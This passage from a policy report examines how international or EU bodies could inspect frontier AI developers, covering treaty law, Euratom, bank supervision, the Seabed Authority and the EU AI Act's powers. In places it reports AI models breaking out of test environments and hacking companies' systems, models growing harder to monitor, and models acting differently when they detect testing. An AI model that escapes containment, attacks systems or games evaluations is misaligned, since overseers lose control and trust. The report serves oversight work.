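A more serious problem arises if the international body makes rules or gives orders. The members of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, meet regularly to decide how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, each country may still use. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more than these decisions permitted. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the decisions were political commitments between governments, which American courts could not enforce as law. It said that treating them as law would raise serious doubts about whether Congress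 may hand lawmaking to an international body, but it did not settle that constitutional question.

An international AI inspectorate would face the same doubt whenever it raised its safety standard after Congress had approved the treaty. The safest solution would be to have an American agency adopt each new standard and issue each order itself. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement within the United States in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company works out how much telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund. The court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission keeps control of the decision. By the same reasoning, international experts could probably examine a developer and recommend a pause, which an American regulator could then order. The drawback is that the regulator could also ignore the recommendation.

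Congress has occasionally gone further. Under the North American trade agreements, panels of American and foreign experts can review US anti-dumping duties in place of American courts, and their rulings bind the federal agencies. Critics argued that this gave government power to people no president had appointed. An appeals court dismissed their main challenge in 1997 without ruling on that argument, because the plaintiffs could not show that the panels had harmed them. A developer could show harm if inspectors had entered its laboratory.

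*Bond v. United States* (2014), often cited in arguments about treaties, matters less for AI than people tend to assume. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car, letterbox and door of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not made clear that the law covered a local assault of this kind. Three justices would have gone further and limited what Congress may do to carry out a treaty.

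An AI statute could address the majority's concern by naming the companies and activities it covers. It would probably survive even under the stricter view, because frontier developers sell their services across state and national borders, and Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce without a treaty. *NRDC v. EPA* would be a bigger problem for a drafter because it concerns who has the authority to give orders.

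The United States could still easily leave a treaty regime that passed all these tests. Joining requires either approval by two-thirds of the Senate or an ordinary law passed by both houses. But a later Congress can override either kind of agreement by simple majority, subject to the president's veto, and presidents have often withdrawn from treaties on their own.

### Supranational law in Europe

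European states have solved the enforcement problem for two industries by giving a common institution power over companies in advance. The older system, for civil nuclear material, dates from 1957, when the six founding members of what is now the EU created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Articles 77 to 84 of its treaty let the European Commission check that companies use uranium and plutonium only for the purposes they have declared.

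Under these articles, anyone who runs a nuclear installation must describe it to the Commission and keep records that the Commission can examine. The Commission employs its own inspectors. It must consult a member state before it sends an inspector there for the first time, but not before later visits. Inspectors then have access at all times to all places, data and people that deal with the safeguarded material. The member state may send officials to accompany them if this doesn't delay the inspection.

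If the operator resists, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can order the inspection itself and ask for the president's approval afterwards. Once the inspection has been ordered, national authorities must make sure the inspectors get access. The home state never decides whether the inspection should take place.

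Article 83 lists four sanctions against companies. The Commission can give a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a fuel plant at Lingen in Germany under administration after the operator, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, had sent enriched uranium to the United States without notifying the Commission. The company sued, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993.

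Euratom also inspects civil plants in France, which has nuclear weapons. This is a better precedent for AI than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts nuclear-armed states, because it shows that a leading power in a technology can accept inspectors it does not control. However, France was accepting inspectors from an institution it had helped to found with close allies. Euratom also formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants, which makes it legally simple to take the material away from an operator, but no public body owns the chips in a developer's data centre.

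Article 84 excludes military material from safeguards, but only if it is being specially processed for defence or is already in a military establishment after such processing. Civil material that a government might one day want for weapons is still covered. In 2005 the Court of Justice applied the exclusion more broadly, ruling that the treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses. The United Kingdom therefore did not have to give the Commission information about waste from a naval training reactor in Greenwich, even though the article in dispute did not mention defence. An exclusion based on military use would be much harder to confine for AI, because the same model can write software for a bank or plan cyberattacks for an army.

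The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014, under Council Regulation 1024/2013. A bank normally counts as large if its assets exceed €30 billion, and the ECB currently supervises about 110 banking groups directly. National authorities still supervise thousands of smaller banks.

The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a team for each large bank, with staff from the ECB and the national supervisors. The team can demand documents, question employees and inspect premises, without notice if necessary. If a bank objects to an inspection, the national authorities must help, and some countries require a judge's permission. The judge may check that the ECB's decision is genuine and that the proposed force isn't arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's own courts can decide whether it is lawful. The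 ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover or withdraw its licence.

The first time an inspection was contested, an AI inspectorate would face the same question of which courts can review what. If a judge in the home state could re-examine the reasons for each inspection, that state would in effect regain its veto. The ECB's rules avoid this by letting local courts check the use of force without giving them control over the inspection programme.

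The ECB's powers stop at the border. It directly supervises JPMorgan's main European bank, in Frankfurt, but not the parent company in New York. To find out what happens there, the ECB has to ask the bank or cooperate with American regulators. Similarly, the EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over companies that supply AI models in Europe, but no power to visit premises outside the EU.

A company can't escape a supranational system by refusing to cooperate, but its home state can withdraw. The United Kingdom left both the EU and Euratom in January 2020, and a British regulator took over from the Commission's inspectors. Creating such a system is also slow. EU members agreed in a 1992 treaty that the ECB could be given power to supervise banks, but it took a financial crisis and a unanimous vote for the ECB to receive that power two decades later.

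### A treaty body that contracts with companies

The International Seabed Authority deals directly with companies, although it is not a supranational body like those in Europe. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the mineral resources of the deep seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind, and lets the Authority organise and control mining there. The United States is not among the Authority's more than 170 members because it has never ratified the convention.

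A company that wants to explore this seabed needs a contract with the Authority and, under Article 153 of the convention, a member state as its sponsor. The company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals, and the state must use its own laws to make the company comply. Article 153 also gives the Authority a right to inspect all installations used for mining activities in the area, and the Authority's standard exploration contract obliges the company to let inspectors board its ships. For serious and persistent violations, the Authority can fine the company or suspend or end its contract. Except in an emergency, it must first give the company a chance to go to court.

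The arrangement doesn't need a power to enter any state's territory because no state owns the deep seabed. A company can claim the minerals only through the Authority. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the convention, confirmed this in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), describing a contractor's rights as derived from the convention's system and inseparable from it.

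That case began when The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, tried to get around the system. It has explored part of the Pacific seabed for years through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, each with a contract from the Authority. In March 2025 it announced that a new American subsidiary would apply to the US government instead. President Trump signed an order in April 2025 to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and the subsidiary applied five days later. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already objected, telling its council in *Statement Announcement by The Metals Company* (Carvalho, 2025) that member states could organise seabed mining only through the Authority.

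The American permits rest on a 1980 statute that Congress passed while states were still negotiating the convention. The United States has changed its legal position little since then. In 1982 it argued that the convention's mining rules were "purely contractual in character" and could not bind countries outside the convention, according to *The United States Clarifies its Position*. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, Alberts and Alegría quote an American official who calls seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests. Carvalho says that mining with only an American permit would be unlawful. BSS's *Trump-backed push for deep-sea mining 'unlawful'* (2026) reports that she predicts "a big amount of litigation" if it happens.

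The Authority responded with an inquiry, the closest thing in this case to a direct inspection of a company. In July 2025 its council asked for information from contractors that might be breaking their obligations. All 21 contractors replied to a first questionnaire and reported no such risk. In March 2026 the Authority asked the subsidiary in Nauru, Nauru Ocean Resources, whether it was helping anyone take seabed resources outside the convention, had acted inconsistently with its own contract, or had shared exploration data with outsiders. The company asked for the legal basis of these questions, then sued together with its sister company in Tonga. Theirs were the first contested cases that the tribunal's seabed chamber had received.

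The company wanted the judges to stop the inquiry, but they did not, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). On 18 July 2026 they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for the company to give meaningful answers. They left the lawfulness of the inquiry for a later judgment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes in *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) that contractors can now challenge the Authority during an investigation, without waiting for a penalty. An AI inspectorate should expect similar challenges from companies with much larger legal budgets, and would do well to write its procedure for questions before it asks any.

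A year after the council ordered the inquiry, the two sides were still arguing about three written questions. The company's 15-year contract was due to expire on 22 July, and the council extended it by five years two days earlier, as PINA reported. The extension cost the Authority some of its bargaining power, but the Authority had promised the judges that it would treat the extension and the inquiry separately. Treating them separately was fair to the company, which would otherwise have lost its contract before anyone had found it at fault. The inquiry continues, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*.

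Sponsorship did not add much pressure either. Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero, took part in the hearing as the sponsoring state and welcomed the extension. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, claims that the country revised its agreement with the company in May 2025 to allow the American plan. A small state that earns money from one company has little reason to police it strictly, and an AI developer free to choose its sponsor would look for such a state.

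In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary filed the first combined application the next day. It covers about 65,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of its first request, and overlaps with areas under contract to its sister companies, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). NOAA found in May that the application met the formal requirements.

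NOAA now expects to decide on certification, the next step, by mid-December 2026. It had earlier aimed for the end of October. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes that certification would not be a permit. An environmental review and another round of public comment would follow, and the company hopes for a final decision by the end of March 2027. NOAA has already certified an exploration application from the same subsidiary. On 30 September, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a court challenge to that decision. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially under either system.

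Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría calculate that in the main region of interest, between Hawaii and Mexico, companies have requested or received from the United States about half as much area as the Authority and its members have set aside for mining over 25 years. The American statute provides for government observers on mining ships, so a company that switches to the American system would have inspectors from one state instead of international ones.

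The Authority can still respond to the switch by ending the contracts of the sister companies, which RNZ (2025) reported that The Metals Company wanted to keep. Members of the convention could also act against ships, suppliers and buyers under their own jurisdiction. But the Authority can't stop the American subsidiary itself, because its power over companies depended on every capable state agreeing that it had no right to license the seabed on its own.

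An AI body modelled on the Authority would start from a weaker position, since developers, engineers and data centres are inside some state's territory. The body would need to control something else that developers can't do without. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but under this plan each company would need an inspection contract before buying them. This plan, too, would need the United States to join.

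### A developer in the United States

A contract could give an international body some access soon. Within the limits of export controls, an American developer can already let foreign evaluators test its models, and an international body could ask for the same access. It should not count on access after a dispute, or on seeing anything the US government decides to keep from foreigners.

A treaty backed by a federal statute could get international inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco. In the legally safest version, an American agency would obtain the warrants, bring in the inspectors and issue any orders. This would be state-mediated inspection for most purposes, with the United States keeping control of enforcement. Other governments could still gain a great deal if the treaty gave them the inspectors' findings. The political obstacle is larger than the constitutional one, because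 Congress would have to pass the statute and then leave it in place.

European supranational law can cover an American developer's offices and sales in the EU, but the EU can't send an inspector to California if the United States objects. For an international body to have Euratom's powers over the company in the United States, the US government would have to let that body give orders to American firms, and *NRDC v. EPA* makes it doubtful that Congress could authorise this.

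A treaty body that inspects companies under contract would depend on the United States joining it. The seabed case suggests that if the United States stayed out, it could offer its companies a domestic licence instead, and they would have good legal grounds under US law for relying on it.

### A developer in China

Chinese developers have less freedom to sign inspection contracts without government approval. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. That wording might not cover an international inspectorate, but other rules restrict the export of data the government considers important, and a company would be unwise to test them. In practice, a contract with a Chinese developer would need Beijing's agreement from the start and could end whenever Beijing withdrew that agreement.

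If the Chinese government did agree, the company would be unlikely to resist. In the United States, by contrast, the government might accept a treaty and a developer could then spend months challenging the first warrant. A treaty with China could give inspectors quick access to a company, but only to what the government wanted them to see. Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law prohibits carrying out treaties in ways that harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest, and an outside inspector could hardly expect a Chinese court to overrule the government on what counts as such harm.

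In 2022, China let American inspectors examine the files of Chinese audit firms because Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. The inspectors came under an agreement between regulators, so the case is better evidence for negotiated access than for a legal right of entry.

China belongs to no supranational body that could give orders to its companies, and nothing suggests that it would join one for AI. It does belong to the Seabed Authority. Chinese contractors hold several exploration contracts with the Authority and answered its January 2026 questionnaire along with the other contractors. They have accepted direct obligations to an international body that has the right to inspect them. However, those inspections would take place on ships in the Pacific, and the Chinese government has never had to decide whether to let international inspectors into a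 computer laboratory in Hangzhou.

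## The European Commission's powers over AI model providers

The European Union's AI Act is the only law under which a supranational authority already supervises AI developers directly. It applies to providers, meaning companies that develop an AI model or product and put it on the market under their own name. The European Commission supervises the providers of the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

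The Act calls these general-purpose AI models because they can do many tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from hackers. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these heavier duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

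### How the Act reaches a company outside Europe

Article 2 of the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Selling access to EU customers over the internet from servers in Texas is enough. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from State A, has customers in Spain, the Commission can question it without asking State A.

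Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company inside it, before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks the provider's documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but the provider does not have to move its engineers or computers there.

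The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law. This extension matters less as developers replace their old models.

### From a question to a fine

Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out the Commission's powers over model providers, and Article 101 sets the fines. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these articles.

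Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. National regulators can ask the Commission to act, as activeMind.legal's *Article 88* sets out, but they cannot open their own cases under these rules. Companies therefore don't face 27 parallel investigations. France also has no formal way to shield Mistral, its leading developer, from investigation.

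The AI Office monitors providers under Article 89 and can act on complaints from companies that build products on another provider's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers began. These companies may notice faults early, but a small firm that depends on one supplier will hesitate to report that supplier.

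A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission what the Act calls a qualified alert. The Commission appointed the 60-member panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, a committee of the member states, but it doesn't have to.

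The Commission's first formal step is usually to request documents or information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis for the others, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model's abilities and training.

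Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission examine the model itself, either because a provider's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. The second ground does not require a prior request for information. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, or through other technical means, including the source code.

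The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets detailed rules that give the Commission access to much more than source code. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the developer could see the questions and train a later model to pass them.

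The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel, select from a standing list or use its normal purchasing procedure. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but this requirement could disqualify many of the best-qualified candidates. For example, the four evaluators that signed contracts with OpenAI would all have to declare them. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission doesn't have to dismiss the expert even if the evidence is very clear.

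If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* of the AI Act (in the Commission's online text) lets it demand that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text calls these demands "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require measures against a systemic risk, but oddly, the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before letting the Commission take a model off the market.

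The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter. Serious cases may be most likely to end this way, since it is quicker than litigation and lets the provider avoid a finding that it broke the law.

Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, including a chance to be heard. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

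Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a demand under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover has tripled since then, the 3% maximum equals only 1% of its current turnover.

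Imposing a fine could take years, so the July rules also allow interim measures. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider appears to have broken the Act. This is probably the most useful power in an emergency and the easiest to challenge in court. The Act's articles on model providers don't mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission had no authority to create them in procedural rules.

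### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act states providers' duties, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, in general terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, explains how providers can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

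Signing the Code is voluntary and gives no immunity. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office mainly checks whether the signatory follows the Code. A provider that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but must show that its own methods are adequate, so it can expect more questions. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

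The Code makes some duties much more precise. For example, a signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI waited four weeks to email Australia about the Medicare breach. The Code gives Australia no rights, but its five-day deadline is an example of a prompt reporting duty.

Unlike the voluntary reports to the OECD, the Code also gives the Commission commitments it can check. A company that leaves the Code must still comply with the Act.

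### What the Commission has done since August

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but they had not yet discussed access. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos, although no law required Anthropic to allow it.

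By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were telling the Commission about incidents before announcing them publicly, according to Commission officials in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI's incident that summer was the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's involved Claude models that had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Commission's new powers were due to begin within days, which may have encouraged the companies to be open.

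The Commission first used its investigatory powers over AI model providers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted and that the 30-odd replies concerned safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account ties that number to copyright and transparency.

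In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission was examining incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation and lists subjects that match the August questions on safety, so the two companies may have been among the unnamed recipients of those questions. A request for information comes before formal proceedings and does not mean that the Commission has found an infringement.

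The Commission then asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to a November report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question matters beyond these break-ins because a regulator that relies on companies' monitoring needs to know whether it still works.

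The Commission appears not to have followed up with an evaluation, order or fine by 24 November. Uuk's newsletter of that date describes an open letter that still urged the Commission to move from information requests to those stronger measures. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, because Article 92 doesn't require publicity.

The slow start is partly deliberate. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers when these aren't sufficient. It had held such talks for a year before August. The Commission has had binding powers for less than four months, which is too short a time to conclude that it is unwilling to use them. But companies won't know how seriously to take an information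 request until they see how the Commission responds to a bad answer.

### Models that never reach the European market

The largest gap in the Commission's powers concerns models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's duties apply only once a developer places a model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point.

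A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Otherwise a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the law indefinitely by calling it a test. The Act's preamble partly supports this reading, because it exempts internal use only where people's rights are not affected, but a court may still reject it.

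Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone as part of a business, and OpenAI did not supply the escaped model to anyone. A judge could find the Commission's purpose sensible and still hold that the text does not cover an accident. The Commission has a firmer basis for asking about any released models that took part and about OpenAI's general risk management procedures.

The Commission can also look at some models before their release. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk, and Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life. This works best for models intended for customers, because a developer that keeps a model for its own researchers, for instance to help build the next one, can argue that the duty to notify never arose.

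A developer can also sell a model elsewhere and withhold it from Europe. The Commission can question the company about the models it sells in the EU, but it would struggle to demand the weights of the withheld model. Ordering the company to withdraw that model from the EU market would achieve nothing, because it isn't sold there, and agents running on it in a data centre abroad could still attack a European hospital.

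The Commission would have even less power over a developer that left Europe altogether. It could still fine the developer for past conduct, but American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. The Commission's main leverage is that most large developers won't want to give up European customers to avoid an audit. That leverage is limited because Europeans would also lose from a withdrawal. The Decoder argues that Europe has no frontier AI companies of its own, so a government or hospital that lost an American model might have no equal replacement.

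### Premises, staff and national security

The articles on model providers don't give the Commission the right to enter a building. Officials can demand the source code and test the weights, but they can't arrive unannounced and interview engineers. The Digital Omnibus added a power of entry for supervising AI systems rather than models, meaning finished products such as a chatbot and the software around its model.

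Article 75a of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the AI Office inspect a provider if it or its corporate group built both the AI model and the product that uses it. The Office can also inspect providers of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National regulators remain responsible for some products, including products for critical infrastructure. During inspections, officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They must tell the national authority beforehand, and it must help them if the company resists, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge's review is limited in the same way as for the European Central Bank's inspections.

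Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in the member states' earlier draft with the competition law powers that Commission officials have long used to search company offices.

| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over a developer's own AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Test it and see its code | Yes | Yes |
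| Enter offices and question staff there | No | Yes, but only within the EU |
| Restrict or withdraw it | Yes | Yes |
| Charge penalties for each day of refusal | Apparently not | Yes |
| Publish final decisions | Not required | Required |

Article 101 mentions periodic payments in its rules for calculating fines, but it doesn't give the Commission power to impose them on model providers. This could matter in a long dispute, because a company that refused access to a model would risk a large fine at the end but wouldn't owe more for each day it refused.

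The two sets of powers could overlap in the case of Larkfield's chatbot. If Larkfield built the chatbot on its own model and has an office in Dublin, the AI Office could inspect that office if it suspected that the chatbot broke the Act. Officials may examine data in any medium, so they might be able to use a computer in Dublin to read files stored in State A. The Act lets them use what they find for the Act's purposes, which seem to include enforcing the rules on models. Nobody has tested either point, and a company could object that the AI Office was using a product inspection as a pretext. If Larkfield had no office in the EU, the AI Office would have no premises to enter.

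Even a broad right of entry would be of little use without enough qualified staff. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's workforce at more than 125, including people who fund research and promote the use of AI. The Digital Omnibus calls for the Commission to provide adequate resources, including enough permanent technical experts, but its preamble doesn't specify how many. Outside experts can help with a particular evaluation, but they can't replace staff who follow the same company from one model to the next and notice when its explanations change.

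The national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems that are used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A product built only for an army falls outside the Act, but a general-purpose model isn't excluded just because an army also uses it. The word "exclusively" provides part of the limit that was missing in the Euratom case about the Greenwich reactor, where the court excluded military uses as a whole.

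The clause also protects the national-security responsibilities of the EU's member states, so the United States cannot invoke it to stop a request. The US government could still use its own law to forbid an American company from handing over model weights. The company would then risk penalties from one government or the other, and it would probably obey the one that can imprison its managers.

### Provider declarations and the call for full enforcement

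Much of the Commission's knowledge still comes from the companies, which assess their own risks, decide which incidents are serious enough to report, and describe their own safeguards. The Code asks for independent testing of models with systemic risk, with exceptions, but the developer usually hires the tester. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer only if it discovers that the answer was misleading.

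This is the main complaint in the open letter that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent to EU leaders, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they want the EU to develop its own means of checking claims about, for example, computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They cite models that can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and attacks by AI systems on European targets.

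Virkkunen says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. According to Arab48, she defends the Act's ability to keep up with the technology, citing the scientific panel's advice and the guidance companies receive on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow for evaluation.

Virkkunen and the letter's signatories agree more than their exchange suggests, since both rely mainly on existing law. Her case is good for models on sale in Europe, because few regulators can demand a model's weights and the same access as the developer's staff. It is weaker for internal models, because the Commission can intervene only under a debatable reading of the Act.

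The signatories are right that legal access is not the same as verification. To check how much computing power a training run used, for instance, the Commission would need records from the data centre and staff who could tell whether they were complete. It could start smaller by choosing one model already on sale and repeating some of its provider's reported tests with logging switched off.

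## What inspectors would examine and how secrets would be protected

The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but most inspection bodies would have to negotiate what they may see, with no agreed standard to cite. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term.

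Testers can be given different degrees of access to a model. Through a public interface, they can send it questions and read its answers, as any customer can. The developer can also let them switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or give them a version that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. Tests without these safeguards show what a criminal could do after getting past them. Specialists call access black-box when testers can't see inside the model, white-box when they can examine its weights and the calculations it performs while producing an answer, and grey-box when they can examine only some of this.

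Inspectors may also need training records, which show what data and methods the developer used and how the model changed during training. They may need computing logs too, which show which chips ran which jobs and when.

### From scope to report

Inspectors begin with the scope, which lists the claims they will check and the parts of the company they will examine. A careless scope can make a correct finding misleading, because developers keep many versions of their models and the best-known one may not be the riskiest. A model that behaves well in a chat window may cause harm once other software lets it run programs. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company by one part of it. To avoid this error, inspectors need a list of all the developer's models (including unreleased ones) and data centres, and of the people responsible for them. Without the list, nobody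 can tell what the report left out, though having it doesn't prove that anything is safe.

Brundage and colleagues propose that inspectors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harm from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that they covered every serious incident involving a frontier system.

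Once the scope is settled, the inspectors request documents such as internal test results, incident reports, training records and the minutes of release decisions. They can use these to check whether the company followed its own rules, for instance whether a model passed the required tests before release and who approved any exception, but not whether the tests were any good. The company also chooses what to hand over, so inspectors should pick some records at random. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal without good reason against the company, as financial auditors do.

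Staff interviews show whether people work the way the documents describe. An engineer may know that her team skips a check when a deadline is close, or that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system. Inspectors need to choose whom they interview, and should preferably talk to them without a manager in the room. An interview rarely proves a technical claim by itself, but inspectors can learn from it which logs to open. Employees also need protection from retaliation for what they tell inspectors.

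The access testers need depends on the claim they are checking. A public interface is enough to check whether a product refuses to help with a particular crime. To find out whether the underlying model is able to help with it, testers need a version without safeguards. To check a developer's claim that training didn't teach the model to deceive people, they need the weights, versions saved during training and the training records, and may still not get a firm answer.

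According to Scholefield and colleagues, AISI has itself said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge probably doesn't pose that danger, but one that passes may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would design tests that could persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Other researchers would make developers prove that a model is safe. An inspection body would have to choose between these positions in advance, because many results will be inconclusive and the outcome will then depend on who bears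 the burden of proof.

Models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested, so a good result may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Inspectors can compare test results with records of ordinary use and look for differences inside the model, but neither method fully solves the problem. This problem is one of the better arguments for giving inspectors more access than a public interface provides.

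Security checks cover who can copy the weights, which systems the company's agents can reach, and whether the monitoring works. The inspectors need computing logs, lists of access permissions, a visit to the data centre and permission to attempt a break-in. They can establish that a control exists and withstood their attack, but not that nobody has already stolen anything. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think other cases have probably stayed hidden.

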